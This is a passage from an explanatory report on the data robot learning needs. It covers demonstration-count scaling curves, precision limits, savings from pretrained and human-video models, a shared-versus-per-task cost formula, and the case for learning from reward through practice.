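| 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 64 | not tested | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The exponential reaches 0.99 at about 57 pairs, or 2,850 demonstrations, compared with 59,550 for the power law. But the pouring scores fit the power law better, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right. Both curves also assume that the gap can shrink to zero. Lin and colleagues recognize that some error may remain however much data they add, but they judged six data points too few to estimate it.

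In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several curve shapes on new data. Their policy receives a box drawn around the target object, and they trained it to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks with 1 to 16 kinds of object. An exponential curve fitted best on both tasks, and a curve that levels off above zero also fitted well. The power-law exponents were −0.76 and −0.72, close to the mouse task's −0.68, but their 95% intervals ran from about −1 to −0.5. They recommend about 16 kinds of object with 50 demonstrations each.

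A developer can use the formula to decide whether to double the number of rooms, but shouldn't use it to plan for a target dozens of times beyond the data. Recording 64 pairs would take 3,200 demonstrations and show which curve the task follows.

### One robot in one place

Most of the variety in the 32-pair recipe is unnecessary for a robot that stays at one station. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used one low-cost arm at one table to train several policies to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Each policy was tested on ten fixed layouts. ACT, a small policy trained from scratch on the task, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations, 11 after 25, 18 after 50, 37 after 100 and 35 after 200. The demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so 100 of them take less than half an hour to record, not counting resets.

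A task takes more demonstrations on hardware that is harder to control. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands with fingers, reports success rates on a task with three kinds of ball of about 7% with 10 demonstrations, 23% with 50, 31% with 100, 65% with 200 and 83% with 438. The success rate was still rising when the data ran out. Researchers who fine-tune a large pretrained model often choose a round number in advance. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), for example, reports collecting 50 demonstrations for each one-arm task and 100 for each two-arm task.

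Tight tolerances raise the number fastest. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm insert a square peg into a hole and varied the clearance P from 10 mm down to 4 mm. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m, n and c are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially. Their constants for a 50% success rate are consistent with base-2 logarithms. On that reading, the task takes about 430 demonstrations at 10 mm, 710 at 7 mm, 1,900 at 5 mm and 7,300 at 4 mm. The last figure is an extrapolation, since their training sets typically held between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations.

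The limit c was 2.35 mm in the basic set-up, and no number of demonstrations would get the policy's error below it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit to 3.85 mm. Randomizing only the objects' positions, not their sizes or angles, lowered it to 1 mm. These results come from simulation, but they suggest why the number of demonstrations needed to unplug a charger is a poor guide to the number needed to plug one in. Pulling a plug out needs a firm grip, while inserting it can require precision of a millimeter or less, which is at or beyond the limit of even the easiest set-up that Xu and colleagues tested. A developer who needs more precision than the limit allows would do better to change the camera, the kind of demonstrations or the training method than to record more of the same demonstrations.

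### Starting from a pretrained model

Lin and colleagues trained each policy for a single task, but its image encoder was already pretrained on a large set of images. When they trained the encoder from scratch instead, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Pretraining on robot data can further reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

The strongest evidence comes from blind, randomized trials at the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports results for a model pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned on new tasks. Over five difficult simulated tasks, the model needed less than 30% of the task data to match a policy trained from scratch. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with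 all of them. Each real-robot comparison used 50 trials per policy. If the 30% figure held for the 32-pair recipe, it would reduce 1,600 demonstrations to about 500, although nobody in these studies tested that combination.

The saving varies a lot between pretrained models. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six of them on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. On one group of ten tasks, five of the models had success rates of 97% to 99% with the full set of 432 demonstrations, but 31% to 94% with 50 demonstrations, five per task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 needed a fifth to a half as many demonstrations as its predecessor, π0, although the two share an architecture. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations than the newer N1.6 and N1.7 in three of the four groups of tasks. A developer choosing a model should therefore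 compare candidates at the number of demonstrations they can collect.

A larger model also helps when demonstrations are scarce. With five demonstrations per task in *ScaleVLA* (2026), the success rate on another group of LIBERO tasks rose from 39.4% to 77.4% when the pretrained part of the model grew from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The difference between model sizes generally narrowed with more demonstrations.

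On Cowling's ball task, a fine-tuned π0.5 lost its advantage over ACT as the number of demonstrations grew. It succeeded in 16 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 after 25, far ahead of ACT. It then stayed near 70%, and from 100 demonstrations on, ACT did at least as well. Cowling warns that the plateau may come from too little training, since every π0.5 model got the same number of training steps, enough for only about two passes through the largest dataset. The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the amount of data. When he used a memory-saving technique that adjusted only 0.07% of π0.5's weights, it succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. When he trained the entire part of the network that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

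Pretraining may help less on unusual hardware. In *DexHoldem* (2026), a robot hand handles cards and chips for Texas Hold'em. Pretraining reduced a model's error in predicting recorded actions by only 1% with 10 demonstrations per movement and 11% with 100. But this is weak evidence about success on the robot, because Lin and colleagues found that such errors often don't reflect real performance.

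### What a poor demonstration is worth

All these counts treat demonstrations as equally useful. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using simulated tasks from a public dataset that labels operators by experience. They trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators. To reach the same success rate at putting a square nut on a rod, policies needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from inexperienced operators, so 62 of these were as useful as 40 from experienced operators. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations also took 1.93 times as long, so the total recording time was about three times as long.

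Much of the difference on this task came from slowness. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished within 25 seconds, and policies that had copied slow operators often took longer. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On a task of moving a can between bins, a longer limit lowered the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference remained.

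Mixing demonstrations from the two groups made them less useful. If each demonstration were as useful in the mixture as in its own group's dataset, a half-and-half dataset for the nut task would have to be 1.22 times as large as one from experienced operators to work as well. It actually had to be about 1.38 times as large, which is 13% more data than expected. With 100 demonstrations and the longer time limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, slightly less than the 52% for policies trained only on inexperienced operators' demonstrations. One possible reason is that the two groups used different methods.

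An operator's success rate is a poor measure of demonstration quality. Xu and colleagues wrote two scripted experts for their simulated peg task. With 5 mm of clearance, a cautious expert that realigned the peg twice at the hole succeeded about 98% of the time, while a direct expert that pushed the peg straight in succeeded about half the time. The researchers kept only successful attempts from both, and training on the direct expert's attempts instead of the cautious expert's improved the precision limit from 2.35 mm to 1.27 mm. They explain that the cautious expert's corrections were ambiguous because similar camera images could come before different actions.

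Pauses can be just as damaging. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. A diffusion policy trained on them never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. After he cut the pauses and retrained, it failed to start in 15 of 150 trials, and its success rate rose from 3% to 33%.

Removing poor demonstrations can therefore help more than adding new ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which dropping the worst demonstrations from a mixed dataset significantly improved the policy, and other work in which choosing varied data without regard to quality did not always help. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) automates the selection. Its method estimates how much each recorded step reduces a policy's error on a separate set of demonstrations, adds up these estimates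 for each demonstration and keeps those with the highest totals. It beat earlier selection methods in simulation and on real robots.

### Noticing when the same room is used up

A developer can find the point of saturation without recording anything new, by training on part of the existing data:

1. Keep a few rooms and objects out of the training data for testing.
2. Train one policy on a quarter of the demonstrations from every training room, one on half and one on all of them. Put each smaller set inside the larger ones, so that the sets differ only in what they add.
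3. Train each policy until it stops improving. With a fixed number of steps, the policy with the most data sees each example least often, and a plateau may only mean too little training.
4. Test all three from the same starting positions, in random order, with a tester who doesn't know which policy is running.

If half the data does as well as all of it, more recordings in those rooms will probably add little, and the next day of work should go to new rooms. In the mouse task with 8 pairs, a quarter of the data already did as well as the full set. If the score is still rising as data is added, each room needs more demonstrations. Testing the policy in one of the training rooms helps explain a low score. If it works there but fails elsewhere, the training data lacks variety. If it fails in both places, it needs more or better demonstrations, or a different training method.

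This check needs enough trials. When Cowling ran the same policy twice on the same ten layouts, the results differed by two successes on average. Two sets of ten trials must differ by about six successes to make chance an unlikely explanation, and even with 40 trials per policy he could not resolve differences smaller than about 25 percentage points. Partial scores help by distinguishing a policy that reaches the plug but drops it from one that never moves. In his experiment, the accuracy of the first grasp improved more steadily with data than the success rate did. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations is much easier to compute, but it can mislead. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the lower error scored 0.72 on the robot and the other 0.90.

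The same method can show what kind of variety to add. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) grouped recordings by what varied in them, such as lighting, table height, camera position or distracting objects. For each factor, they removed its recordings, then added them back in steps and retrained each time. About four points were enough to fit a power law, and they then collected more data for the factors with the steepest predicted gain. In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way raised the average success rate to 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when they spread the same number evenly and 58.5% when all 100 went to the factor with the lowest success rate.

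## How the demand grows with the number of tasks

The 1,600 demonstrations that Lin and colleagues recommend cover one task in many rooms. If a robot had to learn every task from scratch, it would need 1.6 million demonstrations to learn 1,000 such tasks. RT-1's robots each produced about 590 a month, and at that pace a hundred robots would take more than two years to record them. Developers of foundation models hope to need far fewer, because a policy that can already open drawers should need fewer demonstrations to learn to open a cupboard door.

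### A shared cost and a cost per task

A simple formula splits the total into two parts:

total hours = F + N × m

Training a model on N tasks takes F + Nm hours of data, where F is the hours of shared pretraining data and m is the extra hours each task needs after pretraining. If nothing carries over from one task to another, the shared data is useless and the total grows in proportion to N. If something does carry over, m falls as F grows.

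Pretraining on shared data reduces the total hours recorded only above a certain number of tasks. If a task needs m₀ hours from scratch, pretraining saves m₀ − m hours per task and breaks even when N reaches F / (m₀ − m). Suppose 10,000 hours of shared data reduce the need from 10 hours per task to 2. The break-even point is then 1,250 tasks, and a developer with only 50 tasks would record fewer hours by skipping pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's pretrained model pays only for access to it and doesn't have to record the F hours.

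The value of m depends on the success rate and the kind of place. The formula counts hours, not money, and an hour of F can cost much less than an hour of m if a person wearing a camera can record it without a robot.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, measured how m changes with F. They pretrained one model on 500 hours of video from cameras that people wore while working with their hands, and another on 5,000 hours. A third model got no such video. They then fine-tuned each model on 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations per task for 50 simulated two-arm tasks, and tested it in scenes with new backgrounds and tabletops. The 5,000-hour model did better with 5 demonstrations per task than the model without the video did with 50. It succeeded 42.0% of the time with 25 demonstrations per task, compared with 37.9% for the 500-hour model with 50, so ten times as much shared data cut the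 need for task data by at least half.

Suppose that m halves whenever F grows tenfold. Then m = a / F^α, where a is a constant and α is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The cheapest mix of shared and task-specific hours follows from a little calculus:

1. The total is F + N × a × F^−α.
2. More shared data helps as long as one extra hour of it saves more than one hour across all N tasks. The saving drops to exactly one hour when F^(1+α) = α × N × a.
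3. The best F therefore grows in proportion to N^(1/(1+α)), which is N^0.77. At that point the task-specific hours, N × m, come to F / α, or about 3.3 times F.
4. The total also grows as N^0.77. A hundred times as many tasks need about 34 times as many hours, so the hours per task fall by about two thirds.

One comparison in simulation is weak evidence for this value of α. If m fell in inverse proportion to F, a hundred times as many tasks would need only ten times as many hours. Either way, the total grows with N unless m reaches zero, which would mean the robot can do new tasks with no new data.

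### Pooling robot recordings

The first large shared datasets came from research laboratories. DROID, which a group of 13 institutions released in 2024, has 76,000 demonstrations, about 350 hours in all, recorded in 564 scenes with one type of arm. Open X-Embodiment, from 2023, pooled 60 existing datasets into a larger collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Open X-Embodiment also trained RT-1's architecture on part of the pool. In laboratories with little data of their own, the resulting policy succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had been using. In laboratories that already had plenty of data, a network of that size gained nothing from the pool.

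Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a more detailed test of what shared data contributes. The company wanted wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never visited. It combined about 400 hours of recordings from those robots with recordings from other robots and material from the web, then left out one kind of shared data at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

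| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without the older recordings of other types of robot | 67 | 49 |
| Without recordings of stationary robots in many homes | 57 | 31 |

All four versions kept the 400 hours. Removing recordings of robots that could not drive around caused the largest loss, so experience with many homes and objects probably carried over. Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. For tidying, each new home then required almost no extra data. But the company did not design π0.5 to learn new skills or do very dexterous work, and the robot often needed more than one try.

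### Half a million hours without a robot

The robotics company Generalist tested the effect of F with much more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model that learned from 270,000 hours of people handling things in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would collect as much data as DROID contains in about six hours.

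Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. The error in predicting the next action followed

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of pretraining recordings and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The company also ran trials on real robots, in which the evaluators didn't know which model was running. With 5.6 hours of task-specific data, more pretraining again gave higher success. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, required the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Pretraining had improved the results at a given m, but the highest success rates still took a lot of task data.

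GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the pretraining data grew, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

The successor, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. Generalist pretrained it on more than half a million hours of recordings from inexpensive devices that people wore while they worked, and on no robot recordings. The company then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data, from which the model also had to learn to control that robot. Generalist published success rates for three tasks.

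| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

GEN-1 also serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners in a row without help, and in similar runs it folded 86 T-shirts and packed 1,800 blocks. If the vacuum run was typical, GEN-1's success rate on that task is unlikely to be below about 98.5%. However, it did not reach 99% on some of the tasks that the company tried.

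The first two columns give the cleaner test of pretraining, because the from-scratch model was GEN-0 without its pretraining. With the same hour or so of robot data, the from-scratch model reached 19% and the pretrained one reached 64%. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes, since Generalist also used more data and computing power, improved the training methods and changed how the model runs on the robot. It used RL after pretraining too, so the 99% doesn't show what imitation alone can do. The company doesn't say how much of the hour of robot data was demonstrations and how much was practice.

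The size of the improvement also suggests that more pretraining data was only part of the reason. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, though its pretraining dataset was a little less than twice as large. If m halved with each tenfold increase in F, as in the simulated tasks above, the larger dataset would have reduced m by about 17%. Either m falls much faster at this scale or most of the reduction came from the other changes.

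RL probably also explains some of GEN-1's speed. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for both GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0. Generalist reports that GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, which pure imitation rarely achieves, and attributes this partly to learning from experience. Another reason for the speed is that people wearing recording devices move at normal speed, unlike teleoperators.

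If F is 500,000 hours and m is 1 hour, 1,000 tasks would take 501,000 hours of data, nearly all of it shared across tasks. If reaching 99% from scratch took 100 hours per task, pretraining would take fewer total hours only beyond about 5,000 tasks. Generalist can spread the cost of pretraining over many customers and later models. A company that wants robots to do 20 jobs can't, and would do better to pay for access to a model like Generalist's.

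### Five minutes, or one demonstration

In August 2026 Generalist reported a much smaller m in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which covers ten short tasks, including opening zippers, unscrewing jars and taking money out of a wallet. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data in its input. To teach it a task, a person inserts into this input a 3- to 12-second recording of somebody doing the task once. The robot then attempts the task, with no change to the network's weights. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

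Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised the average to 83%. Fine-tuning a robot model typically takes tens of thousands of steps. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist suggests that they slightly rearrange what the model has already learned. On that view, most of the skill was in F before anyone chose the task.

Some of the robot's behavior supports this. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot could also sweep it in with a banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company found no recording in its pretraining data of anyone using a dustpan that way.

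At five minutes each, 1,000 tasks would take only 83 hours of task-specific data. But these tasks are short, and a success rate of 83% is too low for most jobs. A robot that has to do five such steps in a row, each with an independent 83% chance of success, would finish only 39% of the time. Skills from a single demonstration are also more brittle than skills from fine-tuning. Generalist did not publish GEN-1.5's pretraining hours, so nobody outside the company can place it on a curve of m against F.

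### New tasks from familiar skills

Ai, Amin and colleagues tested in *π0.7* whether a model can do new tasks by recombining skills it already has. Their model from Physical Intelligence has about 5 billion parameters and learned from demonstrations by many types of robot, recordings of earlier policies at work, video of people and web data. Each training example also included details of the attempt, such as its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. The operator can then ask the robot for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes.

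These labels help the model learn from a large dataset that includes poor recordings. Ai and colleagues trained versions of their policy on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry data, and on all of it. Adding the poorer recordings could make the policy worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving. Developers who label their data can therefore put much more of it into F.

The robot could often do short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, from a written instruction alone. Longer tasks needed more help. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer can take five minutes and several stages, so a person coached the robot aloud, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then trained a second policy on the coaching sessions to give those instructions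 in the person's place. The robot did about as well with this policy as with the person, and nobody had teleoperated it through the task. The value of m was still above zero, because someone had to do the coaching, but it no longer included recorded movements.

A new robot can require new demonstrations, just as a new task can. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on the pair of large industrial arms used in this test. π0.7 folded T-shirts on the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced teleoperators, also folding on those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The robot gripped the cloth from directly above, while the operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper. If this kind of transfer holds up, a developer with 10 tasks and 5 types of robot would not need to record all 50 combinations.

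To check where the ability comes from, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on new short tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. RT-1's developers had also found that variety of data mattered more than quantity.

Success rates are still lower on new tasks, at 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with often above 90% for familiar tasks, according to Ai and colleagues. They also warn that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new in so large a dataset. Similar kitchen appliances, for example, appeared in the videos of people and in outside datasets. Whether a task is truly new matters more for science than for budgets, because a developer who wants the robot to load an air fryer cares only that it needs no demonstrations.

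π0.7 also matched specialized policies on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, partly because its training data included recordings from the practice of those specialists. Hours that a developer records for one task can therefore become part of F for the next model, which the formula leaves out.

### Can recordings of people replace recordings of robots?

GEN-1 shows that pretraining on people's movements can work, and several groups have measured how the benefit grows with the amount of data. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA model on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video, from which software had reconstructed the wrist and finger movements. They then trained it on a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands to do tasks such as separating a card from a deck, using tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. The robot completed an average of 30%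 of each task with 1,000 hours of human video in pretraining and 71% with 20,000.

The robot still needed data of its own. Zheng and colleagues used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most tasks and 20 for the easiest. In the full recipe, the model first trains on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar things on similar tables, which teaches it how human movements correspond to the robot's. After this stage, a single robot demonstration was enough for up to 88% success at folding a shirt, although the stage had already included folding. The researchers conclude that human data greatly reduces the need for robot data but does not eliminate it.

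Their robot's hands resemble human ones, with 22 movable joints each. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists as open questions how much of the gain depends on that resemblance and whether the method works as well for hands that look nothing like a person's. Zheng and colleagues did find large gains on a robot with three-fingered hands.

Ma and colleagues pretrained models on equal numbers of hours of human or robot data, fine-tuned all of them on the same robot demonstrations and tested them in simulation. At 100 hours, the robot data had a small advantage in unfamiliar conditions, but from 500 hours on, the human data was better. The table shows the success rates in percent.

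| Pretraining data | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of people | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| 5,000 hours of robots | 45.6 | 22.4 |
| 5,000 hours of people | 52.3 | 27.6 |

A thousand hours of human data gave better results than five thousand hours of robot data, probably because the human data was more varied. A person with a camera can record in hundreds of places where nobody would take a robot. Another experiment varied the number of tasks and scenes at each dataset size, and its results imply that 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks are more useful than 100 hours spread over 62 tasks. These tests used one simulated robot and particular robot datasets, so a more varied robot dataset might do better.

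Plain internet video is a much poorer source of training data than its volume suggests, because the video has to come with hand movements. When Ma and colleagues pretrained a model only to predict the next frames of 1,000 hours of video, it succeeded in 3.6% of the hardest tests. Adding reconstructed hand movements for half of the footage raised this to 16.3%. Converting all the recordings to the same coordinates also helped, because each dataset had its own conventions for describing a wrist.

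Pretraining on more human video mainly helps the robot cope with unfamiliar scenes. As the pretraining data in Ma and colleagues' strongest set-up grew from 100 to 50,000 hours, success with new backgrounds rose from 49.1% to 73.2%, while success in the scenes shown in the demonstrations stayed between 87% and 89%. On a real robot with 50 demonstrations per task, pretraining raised average success on four tasks from 57.5% to 87.5%. With a different tablecloth and lighting, pretraining raised average success from 2.5% to 67.5%. The researchers ran only ten trials per task in each condition, but a difference of 65 points is too large to be due to chance.

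On real robots, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports the same upward trend on four tasks as human data grew from zero to 7,831 hours, with the robot data held fixed. Dyna Robotics (2026) used the most video, more than a million hours recorded from a first-person view. The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives the model's average score on 14 tasks after fine-tuning on robot data: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Turning a key in a lockbox failed every time up to 100,000 hours and succeeded 90% of the time at a million. A single task can thus improve suddenly while the average rises smoothly, so a developer can't predict progress on one task from the average. Dyna Robotics puts the fine-tuning for a new task at just hours.

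In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and one of π0.7's developers, argues against relying on substitutes for robot data. He considers simulation, video of people and handheld grippers, and argues that each helps only with movements that it can capture, that also work on the robot, and that look similar enough in both settings for the model to treat them alike. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper, and may learn that each calls for different behavior. Developers can hide the difference, for example by removing a camera view, but the robot then loses useful information. Levine accepts human video as an addition to a large body of robot data, much as RT-2 used web data, but not as a replacement.

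Ma and colleagues ran into this difficulty with cameras. Most video of people comes from one camera on the head, while robots usually have cameras on their wrists too. In one version of their model, adding the wrist views during fine-tuning reduced success with new backgrounds from 46.1% to between 33% and 34%, but leaving them out lowered precision in the simulated peg task. A different version lost only about 2.5 points from the extra views, and training it on about 1,000 hours of human video with wrist cameras recovered most of that loss.

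The evidence so far is against the stronger form of Levine's argument. GEN-1 reached 99% on three tasks with no robot data in pretraining, and adding human video has kept improving results up to a million hours. Levine is right about the last step, since all these systems needed some robot data to become reliable. Ma and colleagues tested a model on 20 real tasks without task-specific training. Training on 14,600 hours of robot data alone gave 20.0% success, and adding 45,900 hours of human recordings raised it to 30.5%. So human recordings can supply most or all of F, but m still has to come largely from the robot.

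### How much shared data would be enough

Goldberg's estimate that robot data lagged 100,000 years behind the data for vision-language models concerns F. He doubts that collection alone can close the gap, and proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can record data as they go. At GEN-0's pace of 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take nearly 1,700 years. Even at a hundred times that pace, it would take 17 years.

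Matching the web matters less if the goal is to make m small rather than zero. Generalist needed about 57 years of recordings, not 100,000, to get m down to an hour for some tasks. It matters more for a robot meant to do anything on request, because each further gain in success requires multiplying the data. Dyna's average score rose by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that continued, 100,000 years of video, or about 877 million hours, would bring it to about 85%. Extending the line nearly a thousandfold beyond the data is as risky as it was for Lin and colleagues' six points, and better training methods could change the slope.

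The number of years is also a loose measure, because an hour of text and an hour of a person stacking shelves do not contain the same amount of useful information. Goldberg's figure is best read as a reason not to expect robots to follow the same path as chatbots on the same schedule, rather than as a target for the size of a robot dataset.

### What general models do reliably

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, graded robots on 14 tasks, looking at reliability, speed, cost and whether the robot could cope with new objects and places. Three of the tasks involve only moving around or carrying things. The grades for the other 11 were as follows.

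| Grade in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | Picking and placing items of different weight and fragility |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

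Purpose-built warehouse systems perform the only task in production, and they exceed 99% reliability because the company can design the building around them. The best commercial record for a general model was in laundry, where Dyna Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for customers in three months and 99% passed inspection. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in folding T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75%.

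Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and advise against assuming it without a test. In plugging tasks, for instance, one robot they cite inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL reports 99% success for robots that connect flexible cables to battery packs, though no robot had attempted the cables inside a PC case. A developer can expect a robot to succeed at plugging one charger into one power strip, but not yet at fitting any plug into any socket.

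GEN-1, GEN-1.5 and π0.7 all came after the review and would raise some of these grades, but they improved different things. GEN-1 is very reliable on a few tasks for which it has an hour of data, while π0.7 succeeds 60% to 80% of the time in unfamiliar kitchens and on unfamiliar tasks. Neither company reported 99% success when both the task and the place were new to the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) reports that the company's customers still collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, got a robot to smooth the edges of machined parts after four days of this process.

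The review also shows that m varies widely between tasks. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most tasks in a public challenge that included using a key and spreading peanut butter, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the challenge's creator explains that somebody teleoperates the robot through each task hundreds of times. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations for lacing a neatly placed shoe, and its robots succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, it used 3,000 demonstrations, and they succeeded 40% of the time.

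A budget that multiplies N by a single average can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Eighty resemble GEN-1's and need one hour each, 15 need nine hours each, and 5 are as hard as lacing a shoe and need 25 hours each (3,000 demonstrations of 30 seconds). The total is 80 + 135 + 125 = 340 hours. The 20 hardest tasks account for 260 of those hours, and the robot would probably still fail at many of them about half the time.

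## Learning a task from reward alone

When a robot trained on thousands of demonstrations still fails to lace a shoe more than half the time, a developer might consider recording none. The robot would then have to learn the movements from practice and a sparse reward.

### The argument for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make this case for AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data is limited, and that a system needs another source once it has learned what that data contains. It can then learn from its own attempts, which become more useful as it improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL.

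Most of Silver and Sutton's essay concerns software, but the argument also applies to robots. A reward is usually easier to state than a skill is to show, since checking that a plug is in its socket is easier than putting it there with a robot's arm. They prefer rewards based on the measured result of an action over ratings that an expert gives before anyone knows the result. A robot that learns from such ratings can't discover a method that the expert would have rated poorly.

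Through practice, a robot can also outperform its teacher, because any better method it finds earns a higher reward. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

Adding more robots can also increase the amount of experience collected. Robots that practice unattended mainly need electricity and maintenance, while each teleoperated robot needs its own operator. Much of this saving in labor disappears if a person has to watch every attempt.

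Sutton goes further and objects to imitation itself. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which experience can then improve. Sutton disagreed, saying that a model that learns only what people did has no goal, so nothing defines a right action. He was talking about language models, but his description also fits behavior cloning, whose training objective contains no term for whether the plug went in. He accepted that a developer could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but said that in practice people get locked into the human knowledge and lose to methods that scale better. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

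Sutton told Patel that people can supply prior knowledge in RL because the reward gives a way to check it. By that standard, the objection is weaker for a robot that starts from demonstrations and then practices with a reward. His warning about getting locked in remains, and experiments can test it.

Patel also brought up seal hunting in the Arctic. It takes so many steps that, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this copying a small addition to trial and error. The number of steps matters a great deal for a robot with a sparse reward.

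### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a task takes H decisions and the robot has to get all of them right. If it gets each one right by chance with probability q, independently of the others, an attempt succeeds with probability q^H, and the first success takes 1/q^H attempts on average. The table is based on 25 seconds per attempt, including the reset.

| Starting policy | Chance of success | Average wait for the first success |
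|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, H = 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7 hours |
| q = 0.5, H = 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 | 890 million years |
| Already succeeds one time in five | 1 in 5 | 2 minutes |

Using more robots doesn't make the 50-step task practical. A thousand robots would still need 890,000 years, because they only divide up work that doubles with each extra decision.

By the same calculation, demonstrations only need to produce a policy that succeeds occasionally. A policy that gets each of 50 decisions right 96.8% of the time completes the task in one attempt out of five. That is poor by most standards, but the policy receives its first reward after about five attempts. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get each decision right 99.98% of the time, and practice can improve it toward that level.

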